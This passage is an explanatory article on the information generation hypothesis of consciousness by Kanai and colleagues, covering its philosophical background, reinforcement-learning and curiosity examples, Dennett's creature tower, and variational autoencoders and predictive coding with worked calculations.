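# Information generation and counterfactual simulation as a proposed function of consciousness

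## What it means to ask what consciousness is for

The information generation hypothesis is a proposal about what consciousness does for the creatures that have it. Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who founded the Tokyo company Araya, developed it with colleagues there, and *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* (Kanai, Chang and colleagues, 2019) sets it out at length. According to the hypothesis, the function of consciousness is to produce internal representations of things that are not happening at the moment, such as a tone that stopped a second ago or the sight of a wave one's hand has not yet made. An animal with that ability can wait before it acts, or imagine a move and then decide against it. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who study consciousness often use the word "consciousness" for different things, and several disputes about the hypothesis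 depend on which meaning a speaker has in mind.

### Experience and access

Most of the difficulty in asking what consciousness is for comes from the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block drew in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. He calls a mental state access-conscious if a representation of its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. These three conditions are sufficient together, but Block does not require the one about speech, because he wants to include chimpanzees. Access consciousness is therefore a matter of what a representation does within a larger system.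 Block thinks phenomenal consciousness is not, though he knows that many philosophers disagree.

Experience and access usually occur together, so unusual cases are needed to distinguish them. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along, but it became available to her for thought only at noon. His example of access without experience builds on blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of the line comes to mind without any visual experience. He knew of no real patient like this, but the case only has to be conceivable for the two concepts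 to differ.

Arguments about the purpose of consciousness easily confuse experience with access to information. A thirsty blindsight patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field, but this does not show that consciousness has the job of making information available for action. The patient lacks access as well as experience, and the lack of access explains his failure to reach almost by definition. The philosopher John Searle argued that consciousness adds flexibility and creativity to behaviour, citing the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's epileptic patients, who could go on walking or playing the piano mechanically during a seizure. Block objects on the same grounds that a patient who threads his way through a crowd presumably sees the people in it, and that his most obvious failure is in planning and decision-making. Block allows that a loss of experience might cause a loss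 of access, but that hypothesis needs evidence of its own.

Kanai's group also argues from cases in which people who lack awareness of something fail at a task. How far Block's objection applies to their argument depends on what they mean by consciousness. They say they are looking for functions that require consciousness in the sense of being awake and able to report a stimulus with confidence, which is close to Block's access consciousness. In an undated interview (Bright, *Creating Artificial Consciousness*), Kanai explicitly applies the hypothesis to access consciousness and gives a separate account of experience as what information feels like from the inside. If the hypothesis covers only access consciousness, Block's objection does not apply to it.

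Kanai has not always kept to that limit. In his slides for the talk *Two problems of Machine Consciousness* (Kanai, 2017), he set phenomenal and access consciousness side by side and said he wanted to abolish the dichotomy. Drawing on Searle, he reasoned that if engineers reproduce the causal structure that an outside observer can study, the inner side should come with it. In the same month, the blogger at Conscious Entities (2017) complained that the opening of an essay by Kanai in the magazine Nautilus did not clearly separate experience from access, but otherwise liked the essay and suspected over-editing.

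### The hard problem and the hard question

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "the hard problem" to the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all. He contrasted it with the easy problems, which include explaining how a system tells stimuli apart, reports its own states, focuses attention and controls its behaviour. Each easy problem can be solved by describing a mechanism that performs the task. But one could apparently describe a creature's whole mechanism and still not know why there is something it is like to be that creature. Chalmers concludes that experience is distinct from the physical. The 2023 paper *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* summarises that position and then traces the problem to the way people think about minds.

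One response is to treat experience as an epiphenomenon, a by-product of brain activity that has no effects, in which case it has no function to find. Kanai's early reply, in Nautilus, was that consciousness must have some important function or evolution would not have given it to us. That doesn't follow, because natural selection also leaves by-products. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and the colour does nothing for an animal while the blood stays inside its veins. The evolutionary argument shows at most that the brain mechanisms that come with experience were useful.

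The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the hard problem altogether. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) asks instead what happens once some content has entered consciousness, and what its arrival causes, enables or changes. He expects that answering this question piece by piece will leave nothing for the hard problem to be about. He thinks researchers have neglected his question partly because of the way experiments work. To get clean data, they ask people to press one button for a tone and another for a click, which suppresses nearly everything else people could do with what they are conscious of. His general answer is that almost anything can happen next. For example, a reader can close her eyes and imagine putting a plastic wastebasket over her head and climbing a rope. Dennett leaves open whether a chimpanzee that knows both objects well could combine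 them in its mind. In his view, consciousness exists to manage this excess of possibilities.

Dennett also takes from artificial intelligence the rule that any theory postulating an internal representation must also postulate something that uses it. For example, an inner picture of tomorrow's route doesn't explain any behaviour unless some part of the system uses it.

In a January 2020 essay on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, Kanai took up the hard question, using Dennett's name for it, but did not adopt Dennett's conclusion. He asks what becomes possible when a stimulus enters consciousness, or when a creature is awake, and sets aside what effects qualia, the felt qualities of experience, might have on physical systems. Answering his question would do little to solve the hard problem.

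### Two senses of "function"

"Function" has two meanings in this debate, and Kanai and colleagues acknowledge using both. In the teleological sense, a trait's function is its purpose, the effect that made it worth having. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. In functionalism, the word means a causal role, and a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

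Whether a machine that simulates the future must be conscious depends on whether consciousness is defined by its function. Anything that traps mice is a mousetrap, whatever it is made of, but a heart-lung machine that pumps a patient's blood during surgery is not a heart. If consciousness is like a heart, a machine could simulate the future superbly and feel nothing, even if simulation is what consciousness is for in animals. If it is like a mousetrap, doing the simulation is enough to make a machine conscious.

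Kanai and colleagues attach a version of their hypothesis to each meaning. The weak version, which concerns purpose, is that generating information is a function of consciousness and that tasks that depend on consciousness require information generation. The strong version is the functionalist claim that any system with the mechanism of information generation is conscious. Experiments on people and patients can provide direct evidence only about the weak version. To accept the strong version, a reader must also accept functionalism about experience, which Block rejects and which no test of memory or planning can establish. There is also no agreed standard for judging the strong version. The 2025 paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* notes that researchers have no consensus on the minimally sufficient conditions for consciousness.

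In slides from as early as 2017, Kanai applied the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour to consciousness. He separated the biological advantage of consciousness, which he put under adaptation, from the necessary and sufficient conditions for it, which he put under mechanism.

### Why experiments make the question hard

Psychologists look for the functions of consciousness largely by finding out what can happen without it. They present a stimulus so that people do not notice it, for instance by flashing it briefly and covering it with a pattern, and then measure what effects it still has. Any function the unnoticed stimulus can still engage does not need awareness. Kanai and colleagues cite reports that several of the functions most people would have named first can occur without awareness: attention, executive control (steering behaviour by a current goal), and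 even working memory (the short-term holding and use of information). The working memory reports are awkward for a hypothesis about bridging gaps in time. Kanai's group collected the tasks that still seemed to require awareness and asked what they had in common.

Asking whether a task can proceed without consciousness is a stricter test than the question of purpose requires, however. Legs are for walking even though some people can cross a room on their hands. Similarly, even if working memory can operate without awareness, awareness might still make it last longer or serve more uses. Something like this seems to hold for vision. Block reports the psychologist Martha Farah's observation that blindsight and related conditions always fall short of normal perception. The drawback of retreating to this defense of the hypothesis is that the claim that consciousness merely helps with a task is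 much harder to refute than the claim that the task cannot proceed without it.

Experimenters judge whether a person was unaware of a stimulus by what the person reports, or by how confident they say they are, and both are measures of access. A volunteer who says "I saw nothing" may have had no experience of the stimulus, or a faint one that she did not trust enough to mention. The experiments are therefore primarily evidence about access, and anyone who draws conclusions from them about experience must also argue that experience and report occur together.

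### What "counterfactual" means in this literature

In ordinary English, a counterfactual statement is contrary to fact. On OUPblog, Kanai uses the word more loosely, for any situation or event that is not happening in front of the agent now. This includes a tone that sounded two seconds ago, even though it actually occurred, and a plan that the agent will carry out in a minute. In Nautilus, he explains the phrase "counterfactual information generation". The information is "counterfactual" because it consists of memories or predictions rather than what is going on outside, and the brain "generates" it by actively forming and testing hypotheses, not only processing what comes in. The 2017 slides extend the word to "implicit" counterfactuals, such as how an object would look from another angle. By 2019, Kanai and colleagues were writing "possibly counterfactual" and treating ordinary perception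 of the present as a product of the same internal models.

The word "counterfactual" has a narrower sense in causal inference, the study of how to work out causes and effects from data. There, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened, given what did. Suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. We first use what happened to learn about her circumstances (perhaps her illness was mild), then work out what would have happened in the same circumstances if she hadn't taken the drug. Predicting whether the next patient will recover if he takes the drug requires a model of what the drug does, but no reasoning back from an outcome, since there is no outcome yet.

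Most of what Kanai's group calls counterfactual does not meet the narrower standard, which requires reasoning about how things might have gone. Holding a tone in mind is memory, and planning is prediction about an action. Regret does qualify, because a person who regrets a choice compares what happened with what would have followed from a different one. Kanai and colleagues suggest that a brain could use information generation to compute that alternative outcome. An animal that responds correctly after a delay has shown that it can retain information, but not that it can reason in this way.

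### Where the hypothesis came from

Before he founded Araya, Kanai led a cognitive neuroscience laboratory at the University of Sussex. In the interview with Bright, he says he came to see neuroscience alone as insufficient and began trying to build consciousness in order to understand it.

The hypothesis was public by the spring of 2017. The *Nautilus* essay, which the blog Flying Singer (2017) discussed on 27 April, already names counterfactual information generation as the common thread in the evidence. The boldest wording is in the slides of Kanai's talk at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, dated 23 May in their file name, which state that agents that can generate counterfactual predictions of their own state in the environment "have consciousness". The slides also quote, with Kanai's comment "Scooped…" underneath, Richard Dawkins's 1976 suggestion that a brain may become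 conscious once it simulates the world so fully that the simulation has to include the brain itself.

Kanai's Japanese conference abstract from the same year, *反実仮想的な情報生成による人工意識の構築* (2017; roughly, "Building artificial consciousness through counterfactual information generation"), already refers to an "information generation theory of consciousness". It is more specific than the slides in some respects. The brain represents events a few seconds in the past or future in a sensory format, as sights or sounds. The agent also needs a model that includes itself, which it acquires by acting on its environment. Kanai reports a prototype agent that chose its actions by generating possible futures. YHouse, which hosted him in New York, announced a talk on the theory for "Wednesday, June 28", a date that fits 2017.

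In *Creating artificial consciousness*, for a 2018 summer school at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, Kanai gave a summary close to the abstract of the later paper and also promised a link to artificial general intelligence. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded that line of work through *Linking Machine Intelligence to Consciousness*, a $222,750 grant to Kanai at Araya that ran from July 2018 to July 2021.

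The full paper, by Ryota Kanai, Acer Chang, Yen Yu, Ildefons Magrans de Abril, Martin Biehl and Nicholas Guttenberg, all from Araya, appeared on 29 November 2019. Under the strong version of its claim, any system that can generate representations detached from its current input must be conscious. This wording drops the 2017 claim's mention of the agent's own state, so it covers more systems, although the paper elsewhere still refers to models of the environment and the self. The group had not settled on a single theory, and four of the six had released another two months earlier. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) ties the level of consciousness to informational closure, which is roughly how well a process's next state can be predicted from its current one without further information from its surroundings, while the process still carries information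 about them.

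## The hypothesis that consciousness serves to simulate absent events

Kanai and colleagues started from tasks that people seem unable to perform without awareness. They noticed that a reflex would fail at all of them, because the right response depends on something absent at the time, which the brain has to supply.

### The argument from non-reflexive behaviour

A reflex is a response that current input triggers directly, such as a blink at a puff of air. All other behaviour is non-reflexive, including carrying out yesterday's plan or simply delaying a response. Kanai's example in Nautilus' *We Need Conscious Robots* is an agent that waits three seconds before it acts.

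Doctors already use non-reflexive behaviour as a sign of consciousness. Some patients with severe brain injuries have unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, which means they are awake but seem unaware of themselves and their surroundings. Others are in a minimally conscious state and retain some awareness. To tell the two conditions apart, clinicians look for behaviour that a reflex could not produce, such as moving a hand on request. Pulling the hand away from a pinch does not count. Clinicians adopted this criterion because they cannot observe awareness directly, and using it cannot confirm the assumption behind it, so it is weak evidence about the function of consciousness. Kanai and colleagues claim only that the clinical definition appeals to an intuition.

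Kanai and colleagues put more weight on experiments with delays. In trace conditioning, people learn that a tone predicts a puff of air after a silent gap, apparently only if they notice the connection. A brain-damaged patient known as DF could post a letter through a slot whose orientation she could not report, but failed when she had to wait a few seconds in the dark. Kanai and colleagues argue that delays matter because the neural activity caused by overlapping events can interact directly, whereas when events are separated in time, the brain has to retain the earlier one. It cannot have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events and every length of gap, since even a hundred kinds of event and ten possible gaps would require about 100,000 circuits. The brain must therefore select an event worth keeping, which amounts to forming a hypothesis about what predicts what.

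Francis Crick and Christof Koch made a similar proposal in the 1990s. They suggested that visual awareness gives the brain's planning areas the best available interpretation of a scene. Because the primary visual cortex has no direct connections to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, they inferred that activity in the primary visual cortex does not directly produce experience. Kanai and colleagues note that Koch may have changed his position since, but they keep the reasoning about planning.

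They also cite V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein, who proposed in 1997 that qualia have three properties: people can use them for many purposes, they last long enough in short-term memory to inform a choice, and nobody can alter them at will. The first two properties fit a hypothesis about non-reflexive behaviour. The third is harder to reconcile with it, because people can choose to imagine a red ball as green even though they cannot choose to see it that way. Kanai acknowledged this difficulty in his 2017 slides, writing that counterfactuals are "opposite of qualia" and asking why they should matter for phenomenal experience.

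The tasks that seem to need consciousness call for non-reflexive behaviour, and each requires a representation of something absent, whether past, future or merely possible. On this argument, the function of consciousness is therefore to generate such representations from a learned model.

This proposed explanation does not follow strictly from the premises, because the tasks have other things in common. For instance, they all require a person to select a little information and make it available to many parts of the brain, and according to global workspace theory, this sharing is the role of consciousness. Kanai and colleagues regard their hypothesis as compatible with this theory and as an account of the ability that underlies memory, intention and planning.

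Having a representation is also different from generating one. A brain could keep a tone in mind without a learned model, by keeping the neurons that responded to it active. Planning is better evidence for generation, because the brain cannot retain the outcome of an action it has never taken. But the two experiments central to the argument involve delays, where storage is a serious alternative to generation.

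### Intention and planning

The hypothesis is attractive mainly because it would explain, with one ability, several functions that psychologists usually study separately. If a brain can run a learned model of the world without matching sensory input, it can reproduce a stimulus that has just ended, which gives it short-term memory. It can also use the model to predict what would follow from an action it has not taken.

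Kanai and colleagues understand intention as a prediction, made before an action, of what the action would bring about. You can predict how waving your hand in front of your face would look and feel while your hand stays still. Kanai defined intention in his slides, under the heading "Intention explained", as the ability to imagine what would happen. That definition seems incomplete, because I can imagine throwing my phone out of the window in detail without intending to do it. A prediction may supply the content of an intention, but the agent must also decide to act.

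Planning requires a chain of predictions. To plan a trip to the kitchen for coffee, you predict the result of getting up from the couch, then predict the next step from that imagined position. Because each prediction builds on the model's previous output, Kanai and colleagues expect a formal definition of information generation to involve a network structure that lets an agent use its model repeatedly while disconnected from current input.

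*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Kanai co-wrote, adds the cognitive map to keep these imagined sequences coherent. The cognitive map is the brain's internal layout of an environment, which neuroscientists associate with the medial temporal lobe. Juliani and colleagues connect the hypothesis with what the psychologist Endel Tulving called mental time travel, in which a person projects herself into a past or future episode and takes part in it. They distinguish this from replay, in which an animal's brain runs through past experience again, and from preplay, in which it simulates future experience within a limited setting. Mental time travel draws on a much wider range of possible environments and ways of acting. The difference matters for claims about animals, because a rat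 whose brain simulates the next stretch of a maze shows a much narrower ability than a person who imagines moving abroad.

### Model-based and model-free control

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, offers a precise way to explain what simulation is useful for. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a typical problem as having four ingredients: the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, the transitions between states, and the immediate worth of each state. Worth depends on the agent's needs, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. The agent has to find the actions that bring it the most reward in the long run.

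A model-free agent stores a value for each action, learned from past reward, and tends to choose the action with the highest value. It keeps no record of what each action leads to. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares this to a look-up table and traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which actions that lead to reward become more likely. A model-based agent learns which outcome follows each action and works out the value of an action when it needs to choose.

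Suppose an agent stands at a fork where left leads to food worth 10 and right leads to water worth 6. After many trips along both paths, a model-free agent has stored those two numbers, and it goes left. The agent then gets a large meal, so that food is now worth only 1 to it. Its stored value for left remains 10, because it has not yet gone left and found the food disappointing. When it does, it corrects the stored value by a fraction of the prediction error, the difference between what it received and what it expected. If that fraction, the learning rate, is 0.1, the rule is:

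new value = old value + 0.1 × (worth received − old value)

The first trip after the meal lowers the value from 10 to 9.1. Each further trip removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after *n* trips the value is 1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Trips left since the meal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value of going left | 10 | 9.10 | 8.29 | 7.56 | 6.90 | 6.31 | 5.78 |

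If the agent stays full and always takes the path with the higher stored value, it makes six more trips left before it turns right. It collects 6 on those trips, when it could have collected 36 from the water. A model-based agent represents that left leads to food and right to water, and it separately tracks what each is worth now. It compares 1 with 6 and turns right at once.

Model-free control is still useful because, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* describes, it is quick and needs little computation, whereas planning many steps ahead takes more of both time and computation. With two choices at each of ten steps, an agent would have to consider 1,024 sequences to examine every possibility. Brains seem to use both methods. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* relates them to the older distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, and links model-free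 control to brief changes in the firing of dopamine neurons.

An agent can also use a model to train its habits. Kanai and colleagues mention Dyna, a system the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1991. Dyna treats planning as "trying things in your head" and updates stored values from both imagined and real experience. If the agent at the fork could imagine finding the food while full, six imagined trips would update its stored values as much as six real ones, and it could turn right the first time it moved.

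Kanai and colleagues propose that consciousness provides these advantages, and they predict that model-based action selection requires it. But the model-based agent at the fork doesn't need information generation, which they define as producing detailed representations in a sensory format. It can choose without picturing the food or the water, as long as it knows where each path leads and how much each outcome is currently worth. An experiment that found model-based choice without awareness would therefore refute the prediction but not necessarily the hypothesis, because defenders could reply that the choice hadn't required information generation. Testing the hypothesis itself requires a task that people can solve only by constructing sensory detail.

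Such a test must also rule out the possibility that the agent succeeded without a model. If the agent had previously been at the fork both hungry and full, and had stored separate values for each state, it could have turned right immediately. Quick adjustment therefore shows that the agent has a model only when the change is new to it.

### Curiosity and regret

Kanai derives curiosity from the same ability. In Nautilus, he suggests that an agent that imagines a future and is unsure what would happen in it will try to find out. The usual way to make this precise is through expected information gain, the amount by which an agent can expect an action to reduce its uncertainty:

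gain(*a*) = *H*(*S*) − Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *H*(*S* | *o*, *a*)

Here *S* is the hidden fact the agent wants to know, *H* is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and the sum covers every observation *o* that might follow action *a*.

If an agent knows only that food is in one of four equally likely boxes, its uncertainty is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would locate the food. If it opens one box, it has a one in four chance of finding the food and ending its uncertainty. Otherwise three boxes remain, which is about 1.58 bits. On average, opening a box leaves 1.19 bits, a gain of 0.81. If the agent can instead sniff at a pair of boxes and learn whether the food is in either, two candidates always remain, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1. An agent that cares only about information sniffs first, even though sniffing can't get it the food. To make that choice, it has to consider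 observations it has not made, which is why Kanai and colleagues count curiosity as a use of counterfactual representations. They apply the same reasoning to attention, where an eye movement is worth making if the viewer expects to learn from it.

One of their examples is infotaxis, a search strategy for when signals are sparse. An animal far from the source of a smell may get only occasional whiffs, so it can't just move towards stronger concentrations. With infotaxis, it makes the move it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the source. According to Kanai's slides, the calculation combines the chance of reaching the source on the next step with what the animal would learn, if it didn't reach it, from the number of whiffs it detected.

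Kanai and colleagues think that many creatures probably search like this, and they cite a 2014 paper on "maximally informative foraging" by *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. The worm creates a problem for their hypothesis. If it calculates what it would learn from moves it has not made, the hypothesis suggests that it may be conscious. But it may instead follow a simple rule that happens to produce an efficient search, such as turning often near its last meal and then wandering farther away. In that case, behaviour that looks curious does not show that an animal represents anything absent.

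Regret involves looking back at an action the agent took. Chris Frith and Thomas Metzinger proposed in 2016 that a function of consciousness is associated with regret, which requires a self that persists from the choice to its consequences. A person can also anticipate regret before choosing. Kanai and colleagues suggest that evaluating regret helps an agent learn which of its actions caused which results.

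Suppose the agent at the fork goes left after its meal and receives 1. It imagines that turning right would have brought 6, so it has reason to regret losing 5. A model-free agent registers only that left was worse than expected and learns nothing about right. But if the water had dried up that day, turning right would have brought nothing, and there would be nothing to regret. The agent therefore has to work out what would have happened on that occasion, rather than rely on what water is usually worth.

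### The weak and strong versions

Under the weak version, one function of consciousness is to produce representations of absent events and keep them available. Kanai and colleagues explain this as the claim that a system needs information generation to perform the tasks that depend on consciousness. A system that lost this ability through damage should fail at those tasks.

But the prediction that Kanai and colleagues attach to the weak version does not follow from it. They predict that a task depends on consciousness if it has no immediately available correct response and so requires a person to work with internally generated representations. The weak version claims only that consciousness requires information generation, so the brain might also generate information unconsciously for other purposes. The prediction needs its own evidence, especially because they go on to treat success at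 such tasks as an indicator of consciousness.

The strong version of the hypothesis holds that generating counterfactual information is sufficient for a system to be conscious. Kanai and colleagues treat generating such information and being conscious as the same thing. They accept that machines with this ability would be conscious even if they were fairly simple to build, and that these might include a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data such as images and can then decode new ones. They acknowledge that readers may find this unlikely and ask only that the possibility stay open. The philosopher Wanja Wiese has objected to the strong version.

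Kanai and colleagues say that information generation underlies attention and short-term memory, but they also accept reports that attention and working memory can operate without awareness. If these functions always rely on information generation, then information generation can occur without awareness, and the strong version of the hypothesis is false. They could reply that unconscious attention and memory use some other mechanism. To test that reply, researchers would need a way to detect information generation without first determining whether the system is conscious.

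Kanai and colleagues admit that they have no such definition and call for one based on a system's own organisation, without an outside interpreter. Kanai was still working on criteria of that general kind seven years later, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026). In the meantime, Juliani and colleagues restated the hypothesis as an account of access consciousness only, and said there is no ground for assuming that artificial agents have phenomenal consciousness.

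### Dennett's four creatures

Kanai and colleagues also offer an account of when consciousness evolved, based on a scheme from Dennett's *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). Dennett imagines a tower in which creatures on higher floors have more effective ways of generating and testing possible behaviours. Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Their genes fix their behaviour, which is tested by natural selection, so badly designed creatures die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring a reward. They learn within a lifetime, but an early mistake can still kill them.

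Popperian creatures test actions internally before risking them in the world. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this improvement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". To reject bad actions, such a creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment, which must contain much information about the outer one. He warns against thinking of it as a miniature replica that reproduces physical properties, such as the heat of a stove. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also equip their inner environments with tools that others have designed, especially words.

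Kanai and colleagues place the origin of consciousness at the Popperian stage. An animal that could simulate the consequences of an action would have an advantage, since it could learn that a cliff was dangerous without going over the edge and could pursue goals it had never had before. On OUPblog, Kanai describes this flexible use of knowledge as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour and a hint about how consciousness arose.

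The scheme explains why simulation would have been useful, but it does not show that consciousness arose with it. In his lecture, Dennett does not say that consciousness began with Popperian creatures. He suspects that creatures without language could not have had any of the thoughts he and his listeners had had so far during the talk, which would make much of human conscious thought Gregorian.

Dennett also later described the boundary between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures as gradual. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls all four types deliberate caricatures and sketches an animal in between, which ranks its options by an immediate feeling of attraction or disgust. He compares it to a rat with the Garcia effect, which learns from a single bad experience to avoid something, using smell as the cue. Like a Popperian creature, the rat can reject an option before trying it again,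 but it need not picture the illness that would follow. Dennett regards its mechanism as a simpler substitute for a model that involves more comprehension. If animals first tested their options by feeling, they could have begun to reject bad actions in advance well before they could simulate the results in sensory detail, which makes it harder to say where Kanai's group should place the origin of consciousness.

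In the 1976 passage that Kanai quoted in his slides, Dawkins suggested that consciousness arises at the end of the evolution of simulation, once the brain's model of the world includes the brain itself. Kanai and his co-authors propose that it appears when simulation begins. An animal that could simulate a rival's next move but had no model of itself would be conscious under the strong version of their hypothesis, but not under Dawkins's suggestion.

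## How a network or a brain could generate information

To decide which animals or machines generate information, researchers need to know what kind of processing counts as generation. Kanai and colleagues describe generation as perception in reverse. Perception turns many sensory signals into a compact internal description, and generation turns that description back into something in the format of the senses. They illustrate this with a variational autoencoder, a type of artificial neural network, and then look for its counterpart in the brain.

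### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as a way to learn a generative model from data such as photographs. They assume that some process first sets the values of a few hidden quantities, called latent variables, and then produces each picture from those values with some randomness. One latent variable might be the direction of the light. These variables aren't labeled in the data, so the network has to find a useful set during training.

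The system has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable, which describe the range of values likely to have produced that picture. The decoder takes latent values and outputs a picture. There are usually far fewer latent variables than pixels, so the encoder compresses the picture and the decoder decompresses it. Calculating the latent values behind a picture exactly would require considering every possible combination of them, which is impractical when the decoder is a neural network, so the encoder approximates the answer in a single pass. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that using one encoder for every picture avoids a separate search for each.

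During training, a computer draws a random latent value from the encoder's range, feeds it to the decoder and compares the result with the original picture. It then adjusts both networks to increase this quantity:

objective = average of log *p*(*x* | *z*) − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *x* is the picture and *z* is the set of latent values. The first part, the reconstruction term, is higher when the decoder makes the original picture more probable. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the encoder's range, *q*(*z* | *x*), differs from a fixed bell curve, *p*(*z*), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It penalizes codes that are very precise or far from 0. This keeps the codes for real pictures near the middle of the bell curve, so a value picked from there later will probably decode into something sensible.

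For example, take a strip of four pixels lit from one side, and a single latent variable *z* for how strongly the light comes from the right. Suppose the trained decoder computes the four brightnesses, on a scale from 0 to 100, as:

50 − 15*z*, 50 − 5*z*, 50 + 5*z*, 50 + 15*z*

The encoder receives a strip with brightnesses 35, 45, 55 and 65, and outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With *μ* for the mean and *σ* for the standard deviation, Kingma and Welling's formula gives the cost of this code:

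KL = ½ × (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²) = ½ × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A larger standard deviation would make the code shorter, but the random draws would stray further from 1 and the decoder would rebuild the strip less accurately. If the decoder allows for random variation of about 10 in each brightness, the average penalty for poor reconstruction is 2.5*σ*² nats, leaving out a constant. Of the three standard deviations below, 0.5 gives the lowest total of code length and reconstruction penalty.

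| Standard deviation | KL cost | Reconstruction cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.500 | 3.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.625 | 1.443 |
| 0.25 | 1.418 | 0.156 | 1.574 |

Suppose the encoder gave every training strip a mean between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The decoder will almost certainly never have received a value as high as 3. An engineer can still disconnect the encoder and set *z* to 3, and the decoder will output 5, 35, 65 and 95, a strip with much steeper shading than any in the training data. This is a counterfactual representation produced without any input. A real decoder is more complex and might output nonsense this far outside its training range. Kingma and Welling used values closer to the middle of the bell curve. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on faces, each with two latent variables, and decoded a picture at each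 point on a grid of values.

### Predictions and errors in the brain

Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that a variational autoencoder does not look like the networks in a brain. They connect the two through predictive coding, the theory that higher brain areas send predictions down and receive only the errors back. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (Marino, 2020) describes how a higher level holds an estimate of *z*, predicts the activity below it, and uses the errors to revise the estimate.

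Suppose the higher level looks at the same strip and starts from *z* = 0, so that it predicts 50 for every pixel. The errors are −15, −5, 5 and 15. They push the estimate up towards 1, while the bell curve pulls it back towards 0. If each step follows a tenth of the net push, the rule for this strip is:

change in *z* = 0.1 × (5 × (1 − *z*) − *z*)

The estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.78, and settles at about 0.83. The final prediction is 37.5, 45.8, 54.2 and 62.5, slightly flatter than the real strip. The encoder in the earlier example put the mean at 1, which is not quite the best estimate. Marino notes that single-pass encoders tend to give worse estimates than a search.

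The two approaches are closely related mathematically. According to Marino, both increase the same quantity, which neuroscientists call negative free energy, and differ mainly in how they do it. He matches the brain's top-down connections to the generative model and its bottom-up connections to the updating of estimates. Kanai and colleagues add the proposal that decoding, which they equate with top-down prediction, generates conscious experience, while encoding, which they equate with bottom-up errors, does not. They cite reports that feedback from higher to lower sensory areas accompanies conscious perception. Kanai had already made this distinction between encoding and decoding in a 2017 abstract, and had tentatively paired the two with cause and effect information in integrated information theory.

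The mapping is loose, and this affects the hypothesis. An encoder outputs a complete code, while an error signal is only a correction. When a prediction is perfect, nothing travels upward, even though the higher level then has its best description of the scene. The whole loop, including the predictions, therefore does the compression. If so, a brain that uses predictive coding has to generate in order to encode, so it can't first encode a scene unconsciously and then generate a conscious version of it.

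Standard predictive coding also requires the upward connections to have the same strengths as the downward ones. In the example, the weights −15, −5, 5 and 15 turn *z* into a prediction, and the same four weights turn the errors into a correction. Researchers generally doubt that real neurons could copy connection strengths this way. Marino suggests that the brain might instead learn a separate set of upward connections, as a variational autoencoder does. This would make the brain closer to Kanai and colleagues' analogy than to the textbook theory.

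The brain has many levels, and each predicts the one below it. Only the lowest predictions are in a roughly sensory format, so the hypothesis needs to specify which level's predictions a person experiences. Kanai noted in his 2017 slides that the analogy is "not obvious" for individual layers. Prediction alone can't be enough for experience, since even the retina seems to predict parts of its signal from neighbouring points and earlier moments and remove them.

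It is also uncertain how well predictive coding describes the brain. Marino calls the theory "undoubtedly incomplete or incorrect". There is considerable evidence for predictions and prediction errors in sensory areas, but he points out that some classic findings, in which top-down signals change how visual neurons respond, support generative models in general and not predictive coding in particular.

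Kanai and colleagues' hypothesis does not depend entirely on feedback. They say that purely feedforward networks, such as the variational autoencoder, can also generate information, and that the brain just happens to use feedback to do it. This makes the hypothesis more general, but it also limits how much evidence for feedback can support it. If experiments showed that consciousness requires feedback itself, whatever the feedback computes, then a feedforward decoder would generate information without being conscious, and the strong version of the hypothesis would be false.

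### Whether decoding creates information

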